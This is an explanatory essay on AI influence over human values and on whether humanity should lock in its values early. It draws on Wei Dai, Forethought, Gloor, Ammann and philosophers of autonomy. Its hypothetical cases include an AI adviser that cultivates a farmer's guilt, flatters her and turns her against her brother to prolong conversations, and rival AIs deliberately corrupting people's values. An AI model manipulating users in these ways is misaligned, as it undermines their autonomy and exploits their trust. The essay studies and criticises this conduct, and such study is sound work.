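# AI manipulation of human values and the case for committing to values early

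## Human values, how they change, and what it means to commit to them

Artificial intelligence can influence people, as friends and advertisers do, and it may change what they care about as well as what they believe and buy. Some conclude that humanity should settle its values, and perhaps bind itself to them, before this influence grows, but most of the writers who have warned of the danger do not.

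Suppose a dairy farmer, Marta, talks with an AI adviser every evening for a year. At first they discuss feed prices and her accounts, then they move on to other subjects. In January she cares most about keeping the farm her grandparents built. By December she cares more about the suffering of the cows than about keeping the farm, and she sells the herd.

Whether that year taught Marta something or damaged her depends on how the adviser influenced her. In one version, it answers her questions accurately, gives her the best case for keeping the herd along with the case against, and suggests that she ask her vet and her brother what they think. She argues back for months and gradually changes her mind. In another version, the company running the adviser has trained it to prolong conversations. Marta stays longest on the evenings when she feels guilty, so the system steers her toward guilt, praises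 her whenever she gives ground, and hints that her brother would never understand. She gives up the herd in both versions. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when everything the adviser says is true but it leaves out whatever might have kept her from changing her mind.

People already ask AI questions like these. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by the company that makes Claude, examined a random sample of a million conversations. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do next, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. The nearest parallel to Marta's year is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot companions, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other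 people. But a person's well-being can fall without their values changing. Shorter experiments have measured values more directly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found a temporary shift after a single conversation, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a lasting one.

### Values, beliefs and kinds of change

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, as distinct from a factual belief or a passing preference. Marta might come to believe that cows grieve for their calves, or come to prefer oat milk in her coffee, without any change in her values. If she had always cared about animals and sold her herd after learning how her cows lived, she would be acting on an old value and a new fact. One rough test is to ask whether her concern would disappear if the new belief turned out to be false. In practice, it is hard to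 tell a change in values from a change in beliefs, because either could lead her to sell the herd.

Value drift is any change in values over time, whether or not anyone intends or endorses it. It is ordinary. In *AGI and Lock-in*, an analysis of whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list its usual causes in humans as bodily conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They suggest that people respond to these influences because doing so helped their ancestors, but that is no reason to welcome every resulting change. Marta's values would have changed somewhat over the year even without an adviser. Her values in December should therefore be compared with that baseline, the values she would have had anyway, which nobody can observe for a single person.

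Two narrower terms matter most for judging a change morally. Value corruption is change by a process that the person would reject if they understood it. Endorsed change is change by a process that the person understands and accepts. Both definitions depend only on how a person's values changed, so Marta could reach an admirable concern for animals through corruption, or a regrettable indifference to them through endorsed change. Much drift fits neither term. For example, people mellow with age without examining how it happened, and would not object if they did.

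Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. The adviser that cultivates Marta's guilt is a plausible example. But the computer engineer Wei Dai has warned that an AI system might also corrupt values by accident, even if its makers sincerely built it to help.

The definitions don't specify when the person should accept or reject the change, and Marta may judge it differently in January than in December. If a year of flattery has made her fond of flattery, she may fully understand in December how she changed and still approve. Relying only on her judgment in January is no better, because she knew least then and could veto everything she went on to learn.

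### What realists and anti-realists would say about Marta

People also disagree about whether there was anything for Marta to get right. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a slightly weaker definition, on which realists all hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some succeed, but only some realists add that those facts are independent of human thought. Dancy's *Moral realism* (2011) treats this independence as central, holding that people can't make an action right by agreeing that it is, just as they can't make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is.

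Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes three forms of it. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments do not aim at truth, and that "stealing is wrong" works more like a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist regards claims about God. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but hold that these depend on us. The entry illustrates this with a diamond, which would still be made of carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but whose $1000 value depends on what people think it is worth.

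A realist can say that the suffering of Marta's cows mattered all along, at least as much as the farm did, and that she discovered this during the year. If it didn't matter that much, the realist would say she came to a mistaken view, even if she is content with how she reached it. A non-objectivist would say that Marta's attitudes changed but that she discovered no such fact, and would ask whether her new concern fits with the rest of what she cares about and whether she accepts how she came by it. If her attitudes are the standard, tampering with them damages the only standard she has.

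Realists also have reason to worry about AI influence, because even if the truth stays the same whatever happens to Marta, her access to it may not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, facts that do not depend on our mental activity are precisely the ones about which we can all be mistaken. A realist therefore has grounds to distrust both Marta's January and December values, and so to hesitate before making either permanent. Both realism and anti-realism have substantial support among philosophers. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism.

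### Lock-in

Marta can change her mind again next year, but a civilization might reach a point after which its values almost certainly won't change. This is usually called lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of the powerful. Beforehand, many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors. Afterwards, all such actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The probabilities are meant to be those of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations run their course.

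Suppose ten sets of values each have a 10% chance of prevailing in the long run. Then one power wins a war and founds a world government, and two of the ten now have a combined 99% chance of prevailing. Values are now locked in, even if society keeps swinging between those two for a million years.

This is why the definition refers to uncertainty rather than a frozen state. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a more intuitive definition, in which key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this requires specifying who is able or unable to make the change, which is hard to do for beings designed to be averse to making it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes a related point about rulers who could reshape their society but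 never will. The essay also considers a contest between the United States and China for lasting global dominance. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the outcome of the contest could still make a predictable difference to how good the future is.

The definition has acknowledged drawbacks. It sets no precise threshold for how much uncertainty must disappear. It also covers both a ruler who rashly imposes a first guess on everyone and a thoughtful society that would listen to a new argument but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in in this sense is therefore not bad by definition, and someone who objects to it still has to explain what is wrong with the particular values or with how they prevailed.

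### Degrees of commitment

Early value commitment means binding oneself, an institution or an AI system to current values before AI's influence on values grows. These commitments vary widely in strength, and the simplest way to rank them is by who can undo them and what that would take.

A personal vow is the weakest form of commitment. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and to regard the man asking as his "corrupted later self". Parfit thought she would be right to refuse, because on his theory the links between a person's present and past mind can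 weaken until it makes sense to speak of different selves, and only the self who received a promise can release her from it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that the same theory forbids one self to bind another by a promise. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away his land. The wife will have changed over twenty years too, so perhaps her promise has lapsed. If we drop the theory and say that he is the same man throughout, he can bind himself, but he can also release his wife from her promise. Either way, the vow doesn't bind him, and he is held to his ideals only by a legal document and his wife's stubbornness.

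A constitution that allows amendment is harder to undo because many people have to agree. Amending the US Constitution under Article V usually takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. This protects well against a sudden enthusiasm or the corruption of a few officials, but much less against a slow change that reaches nearly everyone, the kind that a widely used AI adviser might produce.

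Some constitutions go further, with clauses that no majority may amend. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects the principle of human dignity in this way. The wording is then safe for as long as the constitution lasts, but judges still decide what dignity requires, and their views can change along with the rest of society's. A country can also replace its constitution.

The most extreme form of commitment is an AI system built to enforce fixed values. Forethought describes a dominant power that trains an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person, to understand and enforce a constitution. The power keeps a copy of the original AI to check later versions for drift. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. If this worked, both the constitution's wording and its meaning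 could stay fixed, and no later majority could replace them.

Personal vows may not always be a weak form of commitment. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. It gives the example of a zealot who chooses to become certain that one religion is true, so that no future evidence could change the belief. With this ability, Parfit's Russian could have fixed his ideals directly instead of relying on his wife to hold him to them.

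### Committing to values or to a procedure

Commitments differ in what they fix as well as in how strong they are. A substantive commitment fixes particular values, while a procedural commitment fixes how values may change and leaves the results open. In January, Marta could have made a substantive commitment by vowing never to sell the herd. She could instead have made a procedural one by vowing not to decide about the herd until she had spent a month away from the adviser and talked it over with her brother. The procedural vow would still have let her end up where she did in December, provided that the reasons still convinced her after the month away.

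The same choice arises for institutions. Finnveden and colleagues think a future AI system could preserve instructions of either kind. Their examples include a substantive instruction, that people should always revere some particular religion, and a procedural one, that civilization should always make its decisions democratically. Another example, always doing what a certain group of humans would have wanted, is procedural in form, but it leaves every later question to the judgment of the same few people, so it may fix nearly as much as a list of values would. They find it plausible that an institution would do well to resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the same mechanisms as locking in a creed.

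Committing to a procedure still means fixing some things, such as who votes and what counts as reflection. How much these choices matter depends partly on whether some form of moral realism is true. Finnveden and colleagues allow that, if it is, institutions that keep doing philosophy might end up behaving much alike from very different starting points. In that case, a society that started with the wrong values could still correct them if it kept inquiring. Without such convergence, small differences in the procedure could lead to lasting differences in what people value.

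Manipulation makes it harder to choose between a procedural commitment and a substantive one. If AI influence has already corrupted voters' values, a procedure such as a vote will make those values official without breaking any of its rules. A substantive commitment does not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on what people later come to think. For the same reason, it would have kept Marta from acting on anything she learned.

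The argument to be tested is that people should commit to their values early because AI systems may manipulate what they value. The conclusion could be false even if the premise is true, since commitment might not stop the corruption of values, or might also stop too many changes that people endorse.

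## The argument for committing before AI influence grows

In 2018 Wei Dai described two problems that he thought AI safety researchers had neglected. AI systems that sincerely serve people could corrupt those people's values by accident, and people could use AI to corrupt each other's values on purpose. Dai did not conclude that anyone should commit to their values early, but the case for doing so depends mostly on these two problems.

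### Corruption by helpful AI

Dai starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. An adversarial example is an input that fools a system. For instance, an image classifier may label a photo of a bus an ostrich after changes too small for people to notice. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it later works in, as when a self-driving car that learned in California has to drive in snow. Dai sees no reason to think human values lack similar weaknesses, since the mind is partly a collection of learning systems that evolution put together without foresight. He calls the resulting failures human safety problems.

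The comparison changed his view. He had assumed that people's values contain something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He came to think that values work sensibly only within a small, poorly marked range of situations and lead to bad behaviour all around it.

A helpful AI could take people outside that range by giving them too much power too quickly. If Marta's adviser offered her a way to breed cows that feel no distress when they lose their calves, nothing she had learned about looking after animals would tell her whether this was a kindness or an outrage, and her answer might depend on how the adviser worded the question. AI could also invent more powerful successors to video games and social media, which some parts of human motivation can't resist. Or it could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for the best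 argument it could find. Even trying to learn what a person wants carries this risk, because a system that tries thousands of options and keeps whichever wins the most approval will find the person's blind spots as well as their deepest wishes.

Dai grants that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but he worries that AI will speed up the invention of new temptations more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

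One reader objected that an AI that shared its user's values would also want to keep the user from being corrupted, and would be clever enough to foresee the danger. Dai replied that many people don't think about this danger or don't much mind it, and an AI that matched their values would be just as indifferent. If a user does care, the AI will still face choices that it can't settle without asking her, and the asking might itself corrupt her. A very cautious AI will make many poor decisions or none at all, while a bolder one may corrupt her despite trying hard not to.

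### Corruption by rivals

Dai's second problem arises when many AI systems work for different owners. Each owner can gain by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai points out two asymmetries in this contest.

First, attackers can measure their success more easily than defenders can. An attacker only has to check whether the target has adopted the intended values or acts in ways more useful to the attacker, and an AI can learn from that kind of feedback. A company selling oat milk could count the farmers who gave up their herds. Marta's own AI would have to judge whether each message about cows had informed her or manipulated her, and nobody knows how to state that difference precisely enough to train a system on it. She could cut off all outside contact, including with other people, who might be repeating what someone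 else's AI told them, but she would then lose most of what helps a person's values mature. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that defenders are at such a disadvantage, because recognizing a manipulative message should take about as much skill as writing one.

The second asymmetry is between people with simple values and people whose values are complex or uncertain. Someone who is sure that only the glory of their god matters can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind. Dai said he couldn't do this, because he still has moral learning to do. People who are certain are therefore easier to protect, and they can still try to convert everyone else. Dai expects that if rival AI systems merged instead of fighting, the terms would reflect their relative power before the merger, so a peaceful settlement wouldn't remove this advantage.

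Dai presents this second asymmetry as a danger, but it also gives people a reason to commit. If firm values are easier to defend, people can protect their values by making them firmer. However, much of the protection comes from having simple values and ignoring new reasons. Someone who simplified their complex values to make them safer would give up part of what they wanted to protect.

### Whether reasoning would protect people

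An AI safety researcher who replied to Dai thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. The researcher expected people's quick intuitions to be badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but people, unlike image classifiers, can also reason explicitly and notice when something is off.

Dai accepted that this check exists. When intuition and reasoning disagree, people feel confused, and the confusion can stop them from acting on a bad argument. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai allowed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly discussion. But he thought it could often be wrong before then, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there. He suggested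 Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which human persuaders had already overcome the check, and he expected it to work less well against AI.

The researcher came to agree with most of this, but thought human judgment might work across a much wider range of situations than Dai feared. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures that barely differ from those they were trained on. Neither of them had measurements to show how wide the range for human judgment is.

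Their disagreement affects which values people should commit to, as well as whether they need to commit at all. People would have to choose those values with the same reasoning they use to judge an AI's arguments. If that reasoning is too weak to withstand a persuasive AI, it may also be too weak to pick values that should never change.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for early commitment is about a closing window. People can still choose their values freely, and later they may not be able to. It has five premises:

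1. Outside influence can reshape what people value.
2. AI will reshape people's values in ways that they would not endorse.
3. Once this has happened, people will not want to go back.
4. Committing to present values now would prevent it.
5. The cost of committing is smaller than the loss it would prevent.

If all five are true, people should commit now.

Few people would deny the first premise, but it poses a problem for the argument. Parents, churches, wars and advertisers have shaped the values people hold today, so those values may already be partly corrupt. The section on the historical record tests this premise and what follows from it.

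The second premise combines a psychological claim about whether AI changes people's values with a judgment about which changes they have reason to reject. The sections on controlled experiments and everyday use address the claim, and those on thought experiments and philosophical accounts of manipulation address the judgment. The premise is also stronger than anything Dai asserted, because he described ways AI could corrupt values, while the argument works only if such corruption is likely.

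The third premise makes the matter urgent, because without it society could wait to see whether AI had corrupted anyone's values and then repair the damage. The reason to believe this premise is that people judge their values by the values they already have. If a year of flattery had made Marta fond of being flattered, she would judge that fondness by her changed values. The change might also be gradual. One writer on AI alignment imagines a society in which most people, on reflection, approve of each change, yet end up with values that would appal those who took the first step.

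People do sometimes leave cults, however, and reject what they learned there. Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of it, since nobody can observe the far future, but he saw severe decline in how people around him argued, on both the left and the right. As possible mechanisms, he suggested that opinions can drift as clothing fashions do, because they work partly as signals, and that new media such as cable news can unintentionally disrupt good habits of discussion. He thought competition between societies may have weeded out some of the worst results in the past, and a safer world might lack that correction. The section on everyday use covers whether AI hardens the values people already hold, which bears on part of the third premise. The section on mathematical models covers what happens when a system judges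 a change by the person's earlier preferences instead of their later ones.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what kind of commitment people make. A vow gives Marta little protection if her adviser can change how she interprets it, and an attacker might hijack values even if a machine enforces them. The section on feasibility examines this premise.

The fifth premise is easy to misread because the drawbacks of a commitment include every improvement it blocks. If measures with fewer drawbacks would prevent most of the corruption, the added benefit of commitment is only in preventing the rest. The section on ethical arguments examines what future generations would lose through commitment, and the sections on filters and laws examine the alternative measures.

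### Comparing commitment with waiting

Some invented numbers show how these premises interact. Suppose a future guided by present values is worth 1 and, for now, that committing guarantees that future. If people wait, their values could be corrupted (a future worth 0.2), improve (1.5), or stay the same (1). The table gives two sets of probabilities for these outcomes, the second for a case with better protection against manipulation.

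| If people wait | Worth | Chance with weak protection | Chance with better protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.2 | 30% | 20% |
| Improvement | 1.5 | 40% | 40% |
| No change | 1 | 30% | 40% |
| **Expected worth of waiting** | | **0.96** | **1.04** |

The expected worth of waiting is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its chance. With weak protection, this is 0.06 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.96, so committing is slightly better. With better protection, it is 0.04 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.04, so waiting is slightly better.

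More generally, an improvement gains 0.5 over the present and corruption loses 0.8, so waiting is better whenever improvement is more than 1.6 times as likely as corruption. If the chance of improvement stays at 40%, waiting and committing are equally good when the chance of corruption is 25%. Nobody can estimate such chances to within five percentage points, so a general sense that AI manipulation is likely isn't enough to show which is better. The answer also depends on how likely improvement is, which warnings about manipulation rarely estimate.

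The comparison also overstates the value of commitment by assuming that it has no downside and always works. If setting it up reduces its value by just 0.05, for example through conflict over whose values to fix, committing is worth 0.95, which is less than waiting even with weak protection. The effect of failure depends on how the commitment fails. A commitment that lapses half the time, leaving people where waiting would have left them, is still worth 0.98. But one that holds nine times out of ten and otherwise locks in corrupted values is worth only 0.92.

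Waiting may be worth more than the table suggests, because people who wait can still commit later if they notice values around them starting to go wrong. This would help little if corruption reached everyone before anyone noticed, which is why the third premise is so important.

### Whose values count as the measure

The figure of 1.5 for improvement leaves open who scores the outcome. A moral realist can say that a future is improved if its guiding values are closer to the truth, whatever people think of it now.

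An anti-realist who judges the future by their present values can count a change in those values as an improvement only if the values favour their own revision, which they may well do. In January, Marta might care most about the farm but also want to be fair to any creature that depends on her, and suspect that she has never thought properly about the cows. By her January values, a year of honest argument that left her caring more about the cows could be a gain. The same year would be a loss if in January she cared about the farm and did not want to become someone who cared less about it.

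Suppose someone has no such wish to revise their values, and rates the "improved" future at 0.9 rather than 1.5. Waiting is then worth 0.72 with weak protection and 0.80 with better protection. Even with no chance of corruption, waiting is worth 0.96 (a 40% chance of 0.9 and a 60% chance of 1), which is still less than 1. This person should commit even if every AI system were perfectly honest. But then the argument no longer depends on manipulation, and it would equally be a reason to avoid good novels and thoughtful friends, since these can also change a person's values.

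One participant in an online debate about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came close to this position. The participant welcomed changes in values that come from learning a fact, as when someone who thinks members of another race are subhuman meets some of them and finds otherwise. But the participant thought a change in what people want for its own sake was almost certainly bad, because no fact could show that it was justified. The participant therefore favoured locking in these deepest values as soon as superintelligence arrives, while leaving everything that serves them free to change.

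The reply was that people often can't say which of their values are deepest, and sometimes want to change even those. Many Christians, for example, want to become better Christians, which includes changing what they want. This is a good argument against committing to any detailed list of values, but a few values may still be so deep and stable that their holders would never want to revise them.

### When to settle and when to keep reflecting

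Anti-realism can support early commitment because, on this view, there is no moral truth that could lead people to correct corrupted values. People who judge those values by their changed attitudes may find nothing wrong with them, so anti-realists have more reason than realists to accept the third premise.

Yet anti-realism can also weaken the case for commitment, because there may be no definite set of values to commit to. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor, who defends anti-realism, calls a person's values under-defined if even complete knowledge of their beliefs and psychology would not identify one set of values as theirs. For instance, someone might want to do good impartially while nothing in their mind settles whether this means creating more happy people or only helping those who exist. If they committed today, they would be making up an answer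 and binding themselves to it.

Such a person might prefer to defer to the values they would reach through moral reflection, with more knowledge and time to think. Gloor distinguishes the setting in which someone reflects, including any help available, from the strategy they follow. Someone with a conservative strategy protects the convictions they already have, while someone with an open-minded strategy puts off forming convictions to learn as much as possible. He thinks most people should avoid both extremes.

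The case for keeping an open mind is strongest when people are unsure how to reason about morality or suspect they have overlooked important options. Past moral change gives them some reason for that suspicion. But Gloor doubts that reflection would reveal the right answers on its own. People would still have to decide which arguments to hear first and how far to trust their intuitions, and different choices might lead the same person to different values. At some point, he argues, they have to end their reflection and commit to certain values. He compares this to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can reasonably define differently. A runner who has chosen the marathon needn't give it up after learning that others prefer to sprint.

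Gloor thinks some people have good reason to commit to their values early. If someone has reflected as well as they can and still feels strongly drawn to certain principles, a poorly understood process of reflection could take away something they care about. He does not think anti-realism alone is a good reason to commit early, because even without moral truths, people can be wrong about what they would value if they were wiser and better informed.

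His advice separates two groups that the closing-window argument treats alike. People with clear, considered convictions have something definite to protect, while people with under-defined values would lose the chance to find out what they think by committing early. Many people belong to the first group on some questions and the second on others. Marta might be settled on honesty but quite undecided about animals, in which case a commitment covering both would suit her badly.

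None of this gives undecided people a reason to trust whatever AI does to them. Gloor has in mind reflection in a setting that the person controls, where an AI assistant answers when asked. An adviser that steers Marta toward guilt does not fit that description. Under-defined values may even be easier to change, because the person has fewer firm convictions with which to resist, and harder to defend, because several different outcomes could each seem like what she would have chosen anyway.

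### Who favours early commitment

No prominent writer on AI appears to defend locking in all present values early. Dai lists hurried lock-in among the failures he fears. People might write their current values into AI systems as fixed goals, or ask their AIs to protect them from value drift when nobody can reliably tell drift from philosophical progress. They would do this to protect themselves from a volatile world, which is also the motive behind the closing-window argument. Dai prefers a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, because a good defence against AI persuasion may require a better understanding of how philosophical reasoning works.

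The philosopher Will MacAskill also argued, in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, that people know too little about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could lead to permanent errors that they can't yet see. The writer who imagined values changing step by step until they were unrecognizable put the chance of something like this at roughly 50%, but still called locking in present values a bad idea and hoped for a middle course, perhaps one that keeps a few very general features of human life.

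Dai estimated that humanity would lose more than 50% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. Both made these estimates quickly in an online exchange, without a model. Even with his lower figures, Christiano thought the problem was about as important as AI alignment, though he guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

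Neither estimate measures the loss that early commitment would prevent, because some of the loss Dai and Christiano feared would come from commitment itself. Dai's question expressly included people who fall for bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Christiano thought the main source of his first 10% was the ability to lock in a view that isn't good enough, and the remedy that most attracted him was to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

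## Thought experiments on endorsed change and corruption

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert a friend has taken him to. He still suspects that the music has something he can't yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and ends up loving jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa is just as indifferent to jazz until she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members, and she comes to love jazz too.

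Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, devised these two cases. Daniel and Elsa both end up loving jazz, which is harmless, so if something went wrong for Elsa, it was in how she came to love it.

### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She takes the term from political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution works rather than whether its decisions are good. She judges the process of change because the result is hard to judge fairly when the person's standard for judging it has also changed.

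She suggests that the important features of the process are how far the person determines the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods then wore down her ability to leave or reconsider.

Ammann finds the change in her third case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a video platform starts recommending clips about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody drugged or threatened Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the platform chose the clips mainly to make money, perhaps in ways that encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann accepts that self-determination can't fully explain what makes a value change legitimate. She wants to test her account on parenting and education, which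 look difficult for it because a small child doesn't choose to learn honesty and has little power to stop the lessons.

Ammann concludes in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

One reader objected that some illegitimate changes may still be acceptable. Crossing a hanging bridge may be safe only if you don't stop halfway. Similarly, a person might want a change, and might still want it if they were wiser and better informed, even though nobody could stop it once it began. A drinker who checks into a clinic that won't let her leave for a month is in roughly this position.

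Ammann took this objection seriously. She granted that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful. She accepted this because she feared that giving up on legitimacy would lead to much worse outcomes. But the objection shows that whether a change is acceptable depends on the person's approval as well as on control over the process, and that approval can depend on when we ask and what they know at the time.

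### Approval beforehand

One option is to ask whether the person would have agreed to the change before it began. Daniel would have, since he set out to bring it about. Elsa presumably would not have, if someone had told her what the cult would do. This test separates the two cases correctly, and it has the advantage of relying on a judgment that the cult hasn't yet influenced.

Early value commitment applies the same criterion to every later change at once.

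People often can't know beforehand what they would be agreeing to. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it. They drink only animal blood, and they say that life now has a meaning it never had before and that a human can't understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you don't know what being a vampire feels like. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question either, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

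Paul thinks some real decisions are like this, such as having a first child, or getting a cochlear implant when one has never heard anything. These experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. She advises choosing based on whether you want to discover who you will become. People who choose change for this reason approve in advance of finding out, but their approval has little to do with which values will result.

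Daniel faces a milder version of the same difficulty, because he can't yet hear what is good about jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard explains why his effort is still rational. Her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes someone who tries to appreciate classical music while knowing that their present grasp of its value is defective. Their reason for going on is proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value they can only partly see. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard calls such people aspirants. The term excludes people who are only working out what their existing values imply, and students who take a music class just for the grade.

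Callard's account covers people who already have an inkling of what they will come to value. But suppose a man takes a job cleaning a jazz club because he needs the money, and after a year he is staying after work to listen. His change fails the criterion because, if asked beforehand, he would have said he had no wish to become a jazz lover. Yet nothing bad has happened to him. A society that committed early to its values would have the same problem with any moral growth it couldn't foresee.

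Accepting every change that a person approves of beforehand can also permit too much. Another of Ammann's readers brought up a pill that makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer and pays them $1 million. A decent person might take one. They would then be slightly readier to take the next, and so on, approving of each step beforehand until they had become someone who would have horrified them at the start.

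### Approval afterwards

Another test is whether the person is glad after the change, which often works but fails when whatever changed them also made them glad. It works for someone who would rather stay on the sofa but makes himself go for a run and is glad he did. It doesn't distinguish Daniel from Elsa, because both are glad, even though the cult made Elsa feel that way.

Harry Frankfurt's work helps explain why her gladness seems to matter. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In one of his examples, a drug addict is happy to be moved by his craving, though he would take the drug even if he weren't. Another addict hates the craving and feels that it isn't really hers. On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict has made his desire his own, and this bears on whether we can hold him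 responsible for acting on it.

A manipulator can produce both a desire and the desire to have it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes Beth, who has been manipulated into wanting to study and also wants to have that desire. Elsa, likewise, loves jazz and is glad that she does.

Frankfurt didn't think this refuted him. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes a passage in which he holds that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided that the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of his mind. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) defends a similar conclusion using the case of a woman whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson. If she then hurts someone out of malice, the malice is real, and Talbert thinks her victim can reasonably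 blame her for it.

Both are writing about responsibility, and may be right about it. Elsa might be fully to blame if she drugs the next recruit, and the cult would still have wronged her. Whether a value is now someone's own is a separate question from whether she acquired it in an acceptable way. Being glad of the value afterwards is better evidence that it is her own than that she acquired it acceptably.

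People's later approval of a choice can mislead even when no one has manipulated them. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and will not wish for a different one. She will therefore be glad she went ahead, but that is a terrible reason for doing so.

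### Approval on learning how the change came about

Elsa might no longer be glad of the change if she read the cult's training manual. A third criterion is therefore whether she would accept the change once she knew how it had happened. The definitions of endorsed change and value corruption both rest on this idea, so they share any weakness it has.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, worked out one of the best-known versions. In it, a person's desire is autonomous, roughly meaning her own, if it meets three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, she didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of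 self-deception.

This handles many cases well. If Elsa would have resisted had she noticed what the drugs were doing to her taste in music, her love of jazz isn't autonomous, however much she enjoys it now. If she noticed and didn't resist only because the drugs had dulled her, her love of jazz fails the second condition. The man who cleans the jazz club passes, since he would hardly have objected to the music growing on him. Finley might or might not have resisted on seeing how the platform chose its clips.

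Christman's version doesn't rule out any method in itself because, he argues, for any process we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. A woman who asks a hypnotist to make her love jazz might therefore pass his test, even if she can't interrupt the treatment. This partly answers the objection about the bridge.

The criterion fails when the influence also changes how the person reacts to learning about it. Elsa might read the whole manual and feel grateful, convinced that the drugs opened her ears. Christman raised this problem for Robert Young's similar view that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Intense enough conditioning could produce that identification. Christman's own second and third conditions are meant to block such cases, but they work only if somebody can tell which influences inhibit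 reflection. Elsa is badly placed to do so, and someone who grew up in the cult would be even worse placed. Christman points out that a manipulator can shape an entire life coherently, leaving no earlier or unaffected attitude to compare with the present one.

Alfred Mele relies on history more heavily than on approval. In his favourite kind of case, an exceptionally nice person who has worked hard to become so wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which someone implanted overnight without her consent, and acts on them that morning. Mele argues that she isn't responsible for what she does if four things are true:

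- Until the manipulation, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having had those values.
- Recent manipulation that she neither agreed to nor brought about has suddenly and radically transformed them.
- Either she can't bring herself to act otherwise, or the only values that would let her do so are also implanted and radically unlike her old ones.

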